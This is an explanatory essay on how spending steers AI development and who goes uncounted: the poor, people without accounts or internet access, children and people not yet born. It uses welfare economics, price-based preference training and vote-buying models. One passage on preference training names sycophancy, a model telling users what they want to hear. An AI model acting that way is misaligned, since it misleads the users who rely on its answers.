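# Who goes unheard when AI behavior follows spending

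## What does it mean for an AI to answer to spending?

A dollar vote is a purchase seen as a vote for the thing bought. Companies make more of what sells and drop what doesn't, so customers together steer production, and each customer's voting power equals what they can spend. Economists developed the idea for ordinary goods, but it also applies to artificial intelligence. The few companies that build the most capable AI systems need revenue, so the people and firms that supply it have some influence over how the systems behave, while people with nothing to spend lack this influence.

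Suppose a bakery sells a plain loaf for $2 and a sourdough for $7. If the sourdough keeps selling out and the plain loaves go stale, the baker will bake more sourdough and fewer plain loaves. Someone who buys ten loaves a week has about ten times the effect of someone who buys one. A hungry person with no money has no effect, because the bakery's takings would be the same if that person weren't hungry. Economists distinguish effective demand, which is a want backed by money, from a want or need alone. Adam Smith drew this distinction in 1776, in the chapter *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities* (Econlib). He wrote that a very poor man who would like a coach and six horses has, in some sense, a demand for one, but nobody will ever bring a coach to market to satisfy it.

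In his 1904 economics textbook, Frank Fetter called the market "a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote", and Ludwig von Mises took up the line in *Human Action*. Economists usually trace the related term "consumer sovereignty" to a 1936 book by William Hutt. According to Persky (1993), Hutt cared more about who holds power in a free society than about efficiency.

### How money reaches an AI system

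Spending can affect which products developers build, how they tune a model's default behavior, and who gets the strongest models.

The choice of products is closest to the bakery. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, in September 2025. Its announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026), OpenAI shut it down because it used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes wider cuts to server-intensive "side projects" while the rival developers xAI and Google were pressing ahead. Neither explanation mentions a shortage of paying customers. Spending probably influenced the decision indirectly. Servers are scarce, and a server that renders videos can't do other work.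 Presumably the other work paid better or looked likely to, but this is a guess, and the planned revival suggests that OpenAI's view of which products justify the servers can change within months.

Default behavior is what a model does when nobody has told it otherwise, including how long its answers run, how readily it agrees with the user, and what it refuses. Developers shape much of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and developers train the model toward the kind they prefer. These people needn't be customers, so spending influences the model through the developer's judgment of what will attract customers. *Position* (2026), a paper which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, treats this commercial pressure as a serious objection to its proposal. Developers need wide adoption and trust, which drives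 them to train on preferences. Buyers might even reject anything else, as consumers did when they stuck with media designed to hold their attention. The paper replies that the harms of such training, among them sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear), could eventually create pressure the other way, but this concedes that the commercial pressure exists now.

Developers also ration access. Every answer from a large model costs its developer money, so developers sell plans with different models, speeds and usage limits. OpenAI changed both model speeds and plan allowances at its developer event in September 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). The headline complaint was a halved quota. A change like this can affect what the AI does for someone without altering any model, because it changes which model they reach, how fast it runs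 and how soon it cuts off.

### What developers do and what they should do

The statement that AI answers to spending can be descriptive or normative. The descriptive claim is that developers follow revenue, so AI behavior drifts toward what paying customers want. The normative claim is that developers should follow revenue, because paying customers are the right people to aim at. On this view, developers should use a payment-weighted target, which is a rule for choosing how an AI should behave that counts each person's wishes by the money they put behind them. Either claim can be true without the other. Someone could accept that developers chase revenue and deplore it, or could think revenue is the right guide and complain that developers follow their own opinions instead.

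The descriptive claim needs evidence from the industry, but theory gives some reason to expect that revenue tracks benefit only loosely. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefit its safety work creates, and a developer that follows revenue responds only to the part of the benefit it can charge for.

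*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a more abstract treatment, lets AI providers value some users or groups of users more than others. Under one of its conditions, each provider's goal is approximately a weighted sum of how well things go for each user, with no negative weights. A weight can be zero, though, and people who aren't users don't appear in the sum.

The case for the normative claim is stronger than it may sound at first. Much of it comes from the economist James Buchanan's comparison of markets with elections. Buchanan (1954), in an article translated into French as *Vote et marché*, points out that the person who chooses in a market is also the person for whom the choice is made. In a market, he writes, "there can be no abstention" (Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014, reproduces the original English). Buyers suffer from their own bad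 choices, so they have a reason to choose carefully, whereas a voter normally loses nothing by voting carelessly. Payment also reveals how much people care. Anyone can click a thumbs-up, but a person who pays $200 a month for a coding assistant has shown that they value it more than whatever else the $200 would have bought. And buyers can leave. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a market of AI providers, none of which shares the user's goals very well. The user can still get the full benefit of a perfectly aligned model by dealing with several of them, provided that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own (in mathematical terms, the user's utility function lies near the convex hull of theirs). Under a payment-weighted target, nobody at an AI company has to decide what is good for everyone else, which appeals to anyone who would not trust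 a few hundred employees with that decision.

Some advocates of pricing would use it to settle only some questions. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, imagines personal AI agents that bargain for their owners. In one example, a delivery truck's agent finds a higher price for entering a street where a family has a child with asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. In Krier's proposal, commercial questions like this are settled by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. Willingness to pay depends on how much a person has, and for community values Krier would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth.

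How far Buchanan's argument applies depends on whether the buyer is also the person affected. Someone who buys a sandwich eats it, but when an employer buys an AI system to screen job applicants, the applicants live with the result. The employer's care in weighing its own costs and benefits does little to protect them. Buchanan acknowledged that although buyers may weigh costs more precisely than voters do, the costs they weigh needn't be the right ones from society's point of view.

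The argument also depends on goods that come in separate units. Buchanan held that the market never overrules a dollar vote because one shopper can buy rye bread while the next buys white. He allowed an exception for indivisible production, where a buyer's dollar is "lost" if too few others buy the product to keep it going. People who still liked Sora in April 2026 were in roughly that position. The default behavior of a model with hundreds of millions of users also looks more like this exception than like buying bread, although personal settings give users some separate choice. Where one default has to serve everybody, people with more money can outvote people with less. Buchanan called buyers' unequal positions an inequality of power, not of freedom, and Mises defended that inequality outright.

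### Access, influence and consideration

"Who does AI serve?" can be a question about access, influence, or consideration. People have access if they can use an AI system. They have influence if their own choices or feedback change how it behaves. They receive consideration if their interests count in how it behaves, whether or not they use it.

Kenya's president said in November 2026 that 33.7 million people had registered for public health insurance with the Social Health Authority, compared with about eight million under the earlier scheme in 2022, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The authority uses an AI model to estimate what a household can afford to pay from questions about daily life, such as what kind of toilet the home has, what the roof is made of, and whether anyone owns a radio. *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026) found that the model systematically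 overcharged the people who could least afford it and undercharged the well-off. The government had received a warning about this and launched the model anyway. The investigation quotes one recommendation to focus on managing risk in the short term and leave the model's accuracy for later.

Grace, a mother of ten, is one of roughly 100,000 volunteers who deliver basic health services for the Kenyan government. She works in Embakasi, on the eastern edge of Nairobi, and helps dozens of people a week fill in the questionnaire on their phones. The system then shows how much the household must pay for the year. Using the system every day doesn't give Grace influence over it. She can see that a family of day laborers has received a bill it can't pay, but the model will still score the next family in the same way.

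The families are a less clean case, because answering the questions might count as a thin sort of access. A baby in the same house has not even that. The baby can't operate the questionnaire or complain about the result, yet whether the household can afford its health cover turns on the number that comes back. What the baby needs is consideration: a model whose builders treat an overcharge to a poor family as a serious error and fix it. (The buyer here was a government, so the case is no evidence that the pursuit of revenue caused the overcharging.)

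People can pay for access to an AI, and their spending influences its behavior when enough money moves in the same direction. If the AI's target weights people's interests by how much they pay, only payers and the people they happen to care about are considered.

### Four groups and three tests

Four groups can spend little or nothing on AI products. The global poor spend nearly all their money on necessities. People without bank accounts or internet access may have spare cash but no way to pay for an online service. Children have their own interests, but adults hold most of the money and choose most of the products. People not yet born can't buy anything, though AI systems built now may shape the world they are born into. The groups overlap, since many poor people are children and many lack bank accounts, but they go unheard for different reasons, and the possible remedies differ too.

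Some absences are correctable gaps, which end once budgets, payment channels or buyers change, even though payment still decides how the AI behaves. For example, if a street trader who has cash but no card gets a mobile wallet and a connection, the trader's dollar votes count on the same terms as anyone else's. Other absences are basic defects, which no change within the market can end, because somebody has to decide how much weight the person gets by a judgment made outside the market.

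Three tests help to tell a gap from a defect:

- Can the person hold money?
- Can they spend it on their own behalf?
- Can the market settle the right amount without a judgment from outside?

A poor adult can hold money, even if they have very little now, but someone who will be born in 2100 can't. A trustee could hold a fund for that future person, but the trustee would choose how to spend it. A toddler with a savings account is in between, since the money is legally the toddler's but a parent decides what to do with it. Even if people can't hold money or decide how to spend it, that doesn't yet prove a basic defect in making AI answer to spending, because a proxy buyer, someone who pays for a product on behalf of the person it affects, might choose well enough for them.

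The test about amounts is harder to pass than it looks. Suppose a donor gives every household without an income $50 to spend on AI services. The adults in those households can now hold money and spend it for themselves, and developers have a reason to care what they want. But their purchases only show what they do with $50, not whether they should have received $5 or $500 instead. The donor picked the figure, and it largely determines how much those households count. A defender of markets can answer that most budgets need no justification, because people earned them by selling something that others wanted. That answer has some force for a working adult with a low wage. It is much harder to apply to a toddler, and harder still to someone who doesn't exist yet.

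## How much does a person with no money count?

Under a payment-weighted target, a person counts for as much as they would pay, which depends on both how much they would gain and how much money they have. Economists separate the two with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of income. Quiggin (2023), in *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, concedes that comparing one person's gain with another's takes an ethical judgment, but argues that most ways of making that judgment imply that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The classic way to calculate how much more goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli and treats utility as the logarithm of income.

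With logarithmic utility, equal percentages matter equally: going from $600 to $606 does as much good as going from $60,000 to $60,600. Suppose an AI feature would raise the utility of someone with income y by a small amount g. The most they would pay is the price p that leaves them exactly as well off with the feature as without it:

ln(y − p) + g = ln(y), so p = y(1 − e^(−g)), which is roughly g × y when g is small.

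So a bid is roughly the gain multiplied by the bidder's income. If the income halves, so does the bid, even though the feature would help just as much.

In a hypothetical case, a developer can build only one of three features and picks the one with the highest total bids. Feature A polishes business emails, feature B gives farming advice in a language that current models handle badly, and feature C helps destitute people apply for emergency aid.

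| Feature | People who gain | Income of each | Gain of each | Bid of each | Total bids | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | $60,000 | 0.001 | $60 | $60,000 | 1 |
| B | 9,000 | $600 | 0.01 | $6 | $54,000 | 90 |
| C | 500 | $0 | 0.1 | $0 | $0 | 50 |

The developer builds A, which does a ninetieth as much good as B and a fiftieth as much as C.

If every income below $1,000 doubles, the people who want B bid $12 each, or $108,000 in total, and B wins. A raise of about 12% would have been enough. The people who want C still bid nothing, because doubling an income of zero leaves it at zero.

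The gains in the table are assumed, and the 0.1 for feature C has the weakest basis. For someone on $600, a gain of 0.01 means "as good as a 1% raise", but a percentage raise is meaningless for someone with no income, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Whoever sets the 0.1 has to base it on something else, such as a judgment of how much better the person's life would go.

### Counting lightly and not counting

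The people who want B carry little weight. For the same gain, someone on $60,000 has 100 times the weight of someone on $600. That is harsh, but 100 people on $600 can offset one person on $60,000, and so can one person on $600 who stands to gain 100 times as much. If there are more farmers, or the advice gets better, B's total rises.

The people who want C have no money, so their bids total zero, even if there are five million of them and the feature could save their lives. A developer who follows bids has no reason to build C, even if it costs only a dollar. Their bids also give the developer no reason to avoid a change that hurts them, since they can't pay to prevent it.

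Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in his 1981 book *The Economics of Justice* that society should maximize wealth, measured by what people would pay for things. Hammond (1982), in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, quotes him conceding that people who can't earn a minimally decent living get "no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone with wealth cares about them. Posner admitted that this grates, but thought no major ethical system avoided it.

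Hammond, an economist, thought there were obvious ways to avoid this conclusion. Utilitarianism counts a destitute person's welfare directly. So do theories like those of John Harsanyi and John Rawls, which base rules on what people would choose before they knew their own place in society. Posner objected that people choosing in ignorance would allow for the chance of turning out unproductive, and so would give weight to the claims of those who produce nothing. But that is an objection only if one already thinks those claims should be excluded. Posner's exception for people whom someone wealthy cares about is real, since donors and parents do spend on others, but it makes how much a destitute person counts depend on someone else's feelings.

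### The weights inside a market

The rule "gain times income" also describes what ordinary markets do. Takashi Negishi proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960) that a competitive market reaches the same outcome as a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's welfare weight in that sum is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar.

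In rough outline, a shopper keeps buying each good until the last dollar spent on it brings as much utility as the last dollar spent on anything else. This amount is called λ. A planner hands out each good until the extra utility it brings, multiplied by the recipient's weight, equals the good's price. The shopper and the planner choose the same amounts when the weight is 1/λ. Under logarithmic utility, λ is 1/y, where y is the person's income, so the weight is y. Multiplying each total gain in the table by the income of the people who get it gives 60,000, 54,000 and 0, which are the total bids.

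A person's weight shrinks toward zero as their income does. The theorem doesn't cover someone with nothing, because Negishi assumed that every consumer starts with something and has a positive income.

The proof also concerns goods that people consume separately, whereas many users share a model's default behavior. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, connect these cases by showing that adding up everyone's willingness to pay, with a billionaire's dollar counting the same as a poor person's, is equivalent to maximizing a sum with Negishi's weights. A developer who ranks features by total bids is therefore using those weights, knowingly or not.

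Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which combine an economy with a climate, to work out how far to cut emissions. If such a model has rich and poor regions and maximizes total utility, its solution moves income from the rich regions to the poor ones until incomes are equal. Modelers considered this politically unrealistic and a distraction from climate policy, so they deliberately added the weights, which make a dollar count the same everywhere. One of them, Alan Manne, wrote in 1999 that the weights could be read as each region's "dollar voting rights".

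Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objected that such a model treats human welfare as more valuable in richer places. She also found the models inconsistent, because they count a dollar as worth less to future generations, who will presumably be richer, but drop this principle when they compare regions in the same year. Hardly anyone who used the results knew this, because the modelers described the weights in phrases like "equalizing the shadow price of capital". Her proposed remedies included publishing results both with and without the weights, and openly maximizing money instead of calling it welfare.

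The modelers' best defense is that the weights only describe how markets behave. William Nordhaus, who helped build the climate model RICE, wrote that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and carries no moral force. This is a fair defense of a forecast, but it doesn't support the claim that AI developers *should* follow spending, because that claim requires the weights to be morally right, not just realistic.

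Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, ran RICE with Negishi weights and again with equal weights. If all countries must have the same carbon price, equal weights raise the 2025 price by about 15%. If prices can differ between regions, equal weights cut total emissions by 21%. That is a smaller change than the gap between rich and poor countries might suggest. Lang proves that equal weights raise the shared price only if poorer nations prefer a higher price than richer ones do. In the simulation, Africa has the highest marginal damage and the fastest population growth, and its preferred price is more than double that of the United States.

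The same presumably holds for AI. If rich and poor users both want fewer factual errors, weighting by payment gives poor users what they want by coincidence. The weighting matters when poor users want something that rich users have little use for, such as feature B.

Governments that rely on willingness to pay have sometimes refused to apply it fully. In 1995 a draft chapter for the UN's climate panel valued a death in a developed country at ten times a death in a developing one, broadly in line with what people could pay to avoid the risk. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the panel's negotiated summary implicitly rejected the valuation. As Bressler and Heal describe, American agencies use one average figure for every death, whatever the person's income. They did not derive this equality from a market. The Department of Transportation's figure was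 $11.8 million in 2021.

Bressler and Heal take a good counterargument from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If a regulation makes poor people buy safer cars at a price they think too high, it forces a bad trade on them, so their low willingness to pay is a reason not to impose it. Similarly, making a farmer pay $10 for AI advice worth $6 to him would leave him worse off. But Sunstein's argument, like Buchanan's, depends on the same people getting the benefit and paying for it. It has little force when, for example, one group receives a factory's profits and another breathes its smoke.

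### Training a model on stated prices

Could an AI developer use what prices reveal about how much people care without letting in the effect of wealth?

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that the comparisons labelers make in RLHF aren't always enough to identify the model a person would most like to have. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another spells better. Two people might agree about which answer is better on each prompt and still want different models, because one of them cares more about spelling. Their comparisons would be identical, so a training method that uses only comparisons has to give both people the same model, even though it is the wrong model for one of them.

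Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers the most they would happily spend to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 of these judgments, but they didn't pay anything. In the paper's opening illustration, the prices come out of a fixed total budget, but its description of the labelers' instructions doesn't include one, and its conclusion lists fixed budgets as future work. Standard training pushes the model to favor the better answer. The new version also tries to match the strength of that preference to the stated price, so a $6 improvement affects training more than a 10-cent one.

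In a small test with 401 cases, labelers also said which of two whole models they preferred. The price-based method picked a model they liked at least as much as the alternative 90% of the time, against 83% for the standard method. Whitfill and Slocum then trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the real judgments. The two methods favored the better answer about equally often, 51.6% against 51.1%. When each case was weighted by its stated price, the new method led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but it did worse where the answers differed only in style. Training on prices therefore seems to steer the model toward the improvements that matter. There were five labelers, and they agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small shared set, so it is hard to know how well this would apply to a broader public.

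The wealth effect mostly disappears in a step called rescaling. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If one labeler names $10, $20 and $60 for three improvements, and a poorer one names 10, 20 and 60 cents, their numbers are identical after rescaling. If a bid is gain times income, rescaling cancels the income. It also cancels any real difference in how strongly two people feel overall, so a labeler for whom every answer is a matter of life and death looks the same as one who is mildly interested.

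Rescaling does nothing for people who aren't labelers, because they have no prices to rescale. A farmer on $600 a year would count as much per judgment as a millionaire if the developer hired them both, but the developer decides whom to hire and how many judgments each person gives. A destitute labeler could also take part, since the prices are hypothetical. But if that labeler answered literally, every price would be zero, as would the standard deviation, so rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

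Whitfill and Slocum don't claim to have solved this. They note that they are modeling only the developer's preference, not facing the social choice problem of combining many people's preferences. On that reading, the labelers help work out what the developer wants, and people who aren't consulted receive consideration only if the developer already cares about them. The mathematical guarantee fits this narrower aim. It assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have, which is harmless with one developer but badly wrong when comparing a banker with a farmer.

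### Making extra votes expensive

Another approach lets people buy votes on a collective decision with real money, but each additional vote costs more than the last. In *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, Eguia and Xefteris study this approach for choices between two options in large societies with unequal wealth. Much of the earlier work assumed that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

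Suppose buying *a* votes costs *a* to the power κ (kappa), where κ is greater than 1. People buy until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. If κ is 2, the price of the next vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, so someone willing to pay twice as much buys twice as many. If κ is 4, the price rises with the cube of that number, and the same person buys only about 1.26 times as many. In general, a person's votes are proportional to their willingness to pay raised to the power 1/(κ − 1).

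Eguia and Xefteris illustrate this with American household incomes in 2019, assuming logarithmic utility. If the cost of votes rises with the square of the number bought, a household at the 80th percentile ($142,000) has about 5 times the influence of one at the 20th ($28,000). If it rises with the fourth power, the ratio is only 1.7. The result approaches a plain headcount as the exponent, κ, grows, and rule by whoever is willing to pay most as κ falls toward 1.

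Here is what happens to the three features. The theorem covers two options at a time, so the totals are best read in pairs.

| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost rises with the square (κ = 2) | 60,000 | 54,000 | 0 |
| Cost rises with the cube (κ = 3) | 7,746 | 22,045 | 0 |
| Cost rises with the fourth power (κ = 4) | 3,915 | 16,354 | 0 |
| One person, one vote | 1,000 | 9,000 | 500 |

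A steeper cost rule is a remedy for the farmers that doesn't require giving them any money. By κ = 3 they already beat the email users easily. They can do this even on a tight budget, because each person's purchase is tiny in a large society.

The rule does nothing for the people who want C. Eguia and Xefteris assume that everyone has at least some wealth, so a voter with nothing isn't in their model, but the extension is simple: zero raised to any positive power is zero. With κ at 101, a person willing to pay one cent would have about 92% of the influence of a person willing to pay $60, and a person with nothing would still have none. Their 500 votes appear only when the designer stops charging altogether. (Even then they lose to the email users, who gain far less but outnumber them, because a headcount ignores how much people care.)

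A fixed charge for taking part can also mean that people who would have counted a little don't count at all. Eguia and Xefteris find that if everyone must pay such a charge before buying any votes, in a large society only the people willing to pay the most take part, and only their preferences affect the outcome. A subscription can have a similar effect. If the developer sells feature B only as part of a $20 plan, 9,000 farmers who would each pay $6 for it buy nothing, and their $54,000 of demand never appears in the developer's sales. Eguia and Xefteris suggest that a planner could cover the charge or require a random sample of people to take part.

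Eguia and Xefteris also mention a more thorough fix, setting the price of votes according to each voter's wealth. Under logarithmic utility, someone with $600 would pay a hundredth of what someone with $60,000 pays for the same votes, and the effect of wealth would cancel out. The designer would have to know how much money each voter has and how much less an extra dollar matters to them as they get richer, which Eguia and Xefteris accept isn't always plausible. For a voter with no money, the formula sets the price at zero. That voter could take any number of votes, so the designer would have to decide how many they get.

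## Who lacks purchasing power, and how many are they?

Purchasing power takes both money and a way to spend it, and no agency counts the people who lack it. Several agencies count people who lack one of the two. The World Bank gives the number of people in extreme poverty on its *Poverty* page, and the number of adults with neither a bank account nor a mobile-money account in *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025). ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates how many people are offline. *How many children under 5 worldwide* (2024) calculates the number of children from UN population data.

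| Group | What they lack | Latest count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in extreme poverty | Money | 811 million (2026) |
| Adults without an account | A way to pay online, and often money too | 1.3 billion (2024) |
| People offline | A connection, and often the money for one | 2 billion (2026) |
| People in countries a provider doesn't serve | A permitted way to buy | Differs by provider |
| Children under 18 | Usually money and the legal capacity to buy; for the youngest, the mental capacity too | 2.4 billion (2024) |
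| People not yet born | Existence | Unknown |

The rows overlap heavily, so adding them up would overstate the number of people. The total would be about 6.5 billion, nearly four-fifths of everyone alive, but a six-year-old living on $2 a day in a village without internet would be counted three times. The World Bank's *Child Poverty*, a joint study with UNICEF, found that children make up more than half of all extremely poor people.

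The World Bank's account survey covers people aged 15 and over, so its count of people without an account can be added to the number of children under 15, about 2 billion in 2024, without counting anyone twice. The total is about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world. This is a rough estimate of how many people couldn't pay an online seller by themselves. It includes some children who have prepaid cards, which makes it a little too high, but it also leaves out many people whose accounts can't be used to buy software abroad.

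### Money

The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day. About 2.3 billion people were in extreme poverty in 1990. The latest estimate with enough survey data is 824 million for 2024, or about one person in ten (World Bank, 2026). The projection for 2026 is 811 million.

The $3 is adjusted for local prices, so it means the amount of local money that buys what $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021. In a poor country, that amount usually exchanges for much less than $3. An American company's AI subscription is not adjusted this way unless the company chooses to do it. Suppose local prices are 40% of American ones. Someone exactly on the line then has about $1.20 a day at the market exchange rate, or $438 a year, and a plan at $20 a month would cost $240 of that.

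Even that overstates what many of these people could spend, because many of the surveys measure consumption, including food a family grows for itself. A household can consume $2 worth of goods per person per day and handle very little cash. Still, most extremely poor people probably have some money. With logarithmic utility, a person on $438 has 1/137 of the weight of a person on $60,000 who would gain equally. These people are closer to the farmers who wanted feature B than to the destitute people who wanted feature C, and the poverty count doesn't separate the two groups.

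A broader measure gives a larger number. The UN Development Programme's index, which directly measures hardships such as missed schooling and a lack of clean water or electricity, puts 1.2 billion people in acute poverty, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). That index has recently risen, while the World Bank projects a slight fall in extreme poverty between 2024 and 2026. Population growth partly explains the difference, because it can raise the number of poor people even while many countries cut their poverty rates.

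Both measures treat the household as a unit, which hides some people who can't spend. A wife whose husband controls all the money may live well above $3 a day and have no purchasing power of her own. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (World Bank, 2025) gives some evidence that this matters. Women in the Philippines who used a savings account reported more control over household decisions and bought more of what they needed. In Niger, cash transfers sent by mobile phone strengthened women's bargaining power. In both cases, who held the money seems to have affected what it was spent on, so household income is a poor guide to whose wishes the spending reflects.

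### A way to pay

The 1.3 billion adults without an account seem the easiest group to bring into the market. About 900 million of them own a mobile phone, including 530 million with a smartphone, which can run both a payment app and a chatbot. The World Bank's *Digital technology is unlocking financial inclusion* notes that many also have the identity documents and registered SIM cards that providers ask for. The street trader with cash but no card is in this group, and that trader's absence from the market can be corrected.

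But the trader isn't typical of adults without accounts, who most often cite lack of money when the World Bank asks why they don't have one. An account would let them make payments, but they would have very little to spend, so their weight under a payment-weighted target would rise only slightly above zero. That is still worth having because there are hundreds of millions of them, but it would fix less of the problem than you'd expect from the phone figures.

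Having an account doesn't settle the matter either. The World Bank's figures for low- and middle-income countries in 2024 shrink at each step toward an actual purchase:

| Adults in low- and middle-income countries who | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Have an account | 75% |
| Made or received any digital payment | 61% |
| Paid a shop or other business digitally, in person or online | 42% |

So more than half of these adults made no digital payment to a business, and the 42% includes people whose only such payment was by phone at a market stall. Only about two-thirds of those who shop online pay online. A mobile wallet that works at the stall may not work for a subscription billed in dollars.

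Farmers are especially badly placed to pay for AI. Buyers still pay for crops mostly in cash, and in sub-Saharan Africa only one in five people who receive such payments owns a smartphone. Even if a developer built the farming advice in feature B, many of the people who wanted it would have no practical way to place their $6 bid.

Other people have money and a working bank card but can't buy because the provider doesn't sell to them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot to consumers in mainland China or Russia, whether for legal, political or security reasons. A well-paid engineer in Shanghai has plenty of purchasing power, but none with these two companies. Economists would hardly call this person voiceless, since the engineer's dollar votes can go to Chinese developers' chatbots instead. The loss is worse in a country with no large developer, and it matters more if one company's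 default behavior ends up affecting people everywhere, including those it won't sell to.

This group also shows that purchasing power isn't the same as wealth. More money wouldn't end the engineer's absence, but a change in company policy or the law would end it immediately.

### A connection

ITU estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

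Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile signal. About 97% of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G network, which leaves roughly 250 million people out of range. Even if all of them are offline, about 1.75 billion others are offline despite having coverage. Some of these are very young children, since ITU's percentage is of the whole population, which included 647 million children under five in 2024. Others have no device. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

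Price is a large part of the rest. ITU tracks the price of a standard mobile data package as a share of average income per person. The usual target is 2% or less, and the worldwide median is 1.2%. In the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most fragile economies, the median is 6.1%. At that price, a person who earns half the average income would pay about 12% of their income for the package, before buying a phone or an AI subscription.

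The connection is therefore a kind of entry fee, like the fixed charge in Eguia and Xefteris's vote-buying model. If it costs three dollars a month to get online, the developer never sees the dollar a month that someone would have paid for health advice. (Someone who wants the connection for other reasons, such as talking to relatives, has already paid the fee, so cheaper data would help most where people have few other uses for it.)

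People in low-income countries who do get online may also get less out of it. 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, and the average mobile subscription in a high-income country carries about six times as much data as one in a low-income country. A text chatbot needs little bandwidth, but voice and video need more, and voice is the natural way to reach people who can't read.

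### Children and people not yet born

There were 2.4 billion people under 18 in 2024, slightly fewer than at the 2022 peak. They are the largest of the living groups and the most varied. A 17-year-old with a weekend job has much in common with an adult customer, while a newborn cannot form a wish about software. Contract law, which limits what minors can buy for themselves, treats the two more alike than their abilities justify.

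Children are also poorer than adults. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 2025* (2025) counts 412 million children in extreme poverty, almost one in five, and finds that children are more than twice as likely as adults to be extremely poor. In 2024, 22.3% of children under five were extremely poor, against 14.9% of those aged 15 to 17, so the children least able to speak or choose for themselves are also the most likely to have parents with little money to spend for them. At the higher line of $8.30 a day, which economists use for upper-middle-income countries, 1.4 billion children are poor, more than half the world's total. Their families have little to spend on anything but necessities, which limits any plan that relies on parents to buy on their children's behalf.

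People not yet born cannot be surveyed, but population projections give some idea of how many there will be. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The number of people born will be much larger than this net rise of 2 billion, because most people alive today will have died by 2100. The 647 million children under five in 2024 imply about 130 million births a year, and the 550 million projected for 2100 imply about 110 million. At an average of 120 million a year, around 9 billion people will be born by 2100, more than are alive today.

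These people spend nothing today, however many of them there turn out to be. Any exact figure is unreliable, and their number depends partly on choices that people haven't made yet, perhaps including choices about AI.

### Who uses AI now

Surveys of accounts and connections show who *could* buy AI services. Data on actual use also show a gap between rich and poor countries, though it is smaller than the income gap.

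Microsoft estimates that in the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used a generative AI product, against 16.2% in the Global South. It extrapolates from anonymized usage data from its own software, adjusting for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. This method covers many countries consistently, which would be hard to do with a survey. The estimates are weaker where people mostly go online by phone, because Microsoft has much less data from cheap Android handsets than from Windows computers and has to rely more on the adjustments. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

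By a rough estimate, internet access explains about half of that gap. Roughly 1.4 billion people live in high-income countries, so ITU's figures imply that about 72% of everyone else uses the internet. If about 31% of internet users everywhere used AI, as seems to be the case in rich countries, the share of people using it in the Global South would be about 22%. The actual share is 16.2%, and price, language, skills and usefulness have to explain the rest of the gap. The country groupings don't match exactly and the age ranges differ, so "about half" could easily be a third or two-thirds.

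Anthropic has published an index of the use of its model, Claude, that compares each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age people. Anthropic found that each 1% of extra GDP per head goes with about 0.7% more use per head. This correlation doesn't establish that income drives AI use, because richer countries also have better internet connections and more office and programming work, which is what many people use Claude for. The index also covers only one company's product, so a country where nearly everyone uses a rival's free app would appear to hardly use AI.

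OpenAI's data from June 2026 are more hopeful, showing ChatGPT spreading to more countries. The two companies' findings are compatible, because a product can gain users in many new places while people in rich countries still use it far more per head, and growth from a small base looks fast. Use per head is the better guide to who counts, because a developer has little reason to care about the language or laws of a country with a few thousand users.

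If Anthropic's exponent of 0.7 held across the whole income range, a country with a hundredth of another's income per head would have about a twenty-fifth of its Claude use per head (100 to the power 0.7 is about 25). Weighting by income would give its people a hundredth of the weight for the same gain. So a developer who learned equally from every conversation would give people in the poorer country, on average, about four times as much weight as one who followed income. The weights would still be very unequal. The usage figure also combines free users with paying ones, who are a small minority, and averages over everyone in a country, so a few thousand well-paid professionals in the capital could account for most of the use while the farmers outside it account for none.

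## Does AI behavior follow the money in practice?

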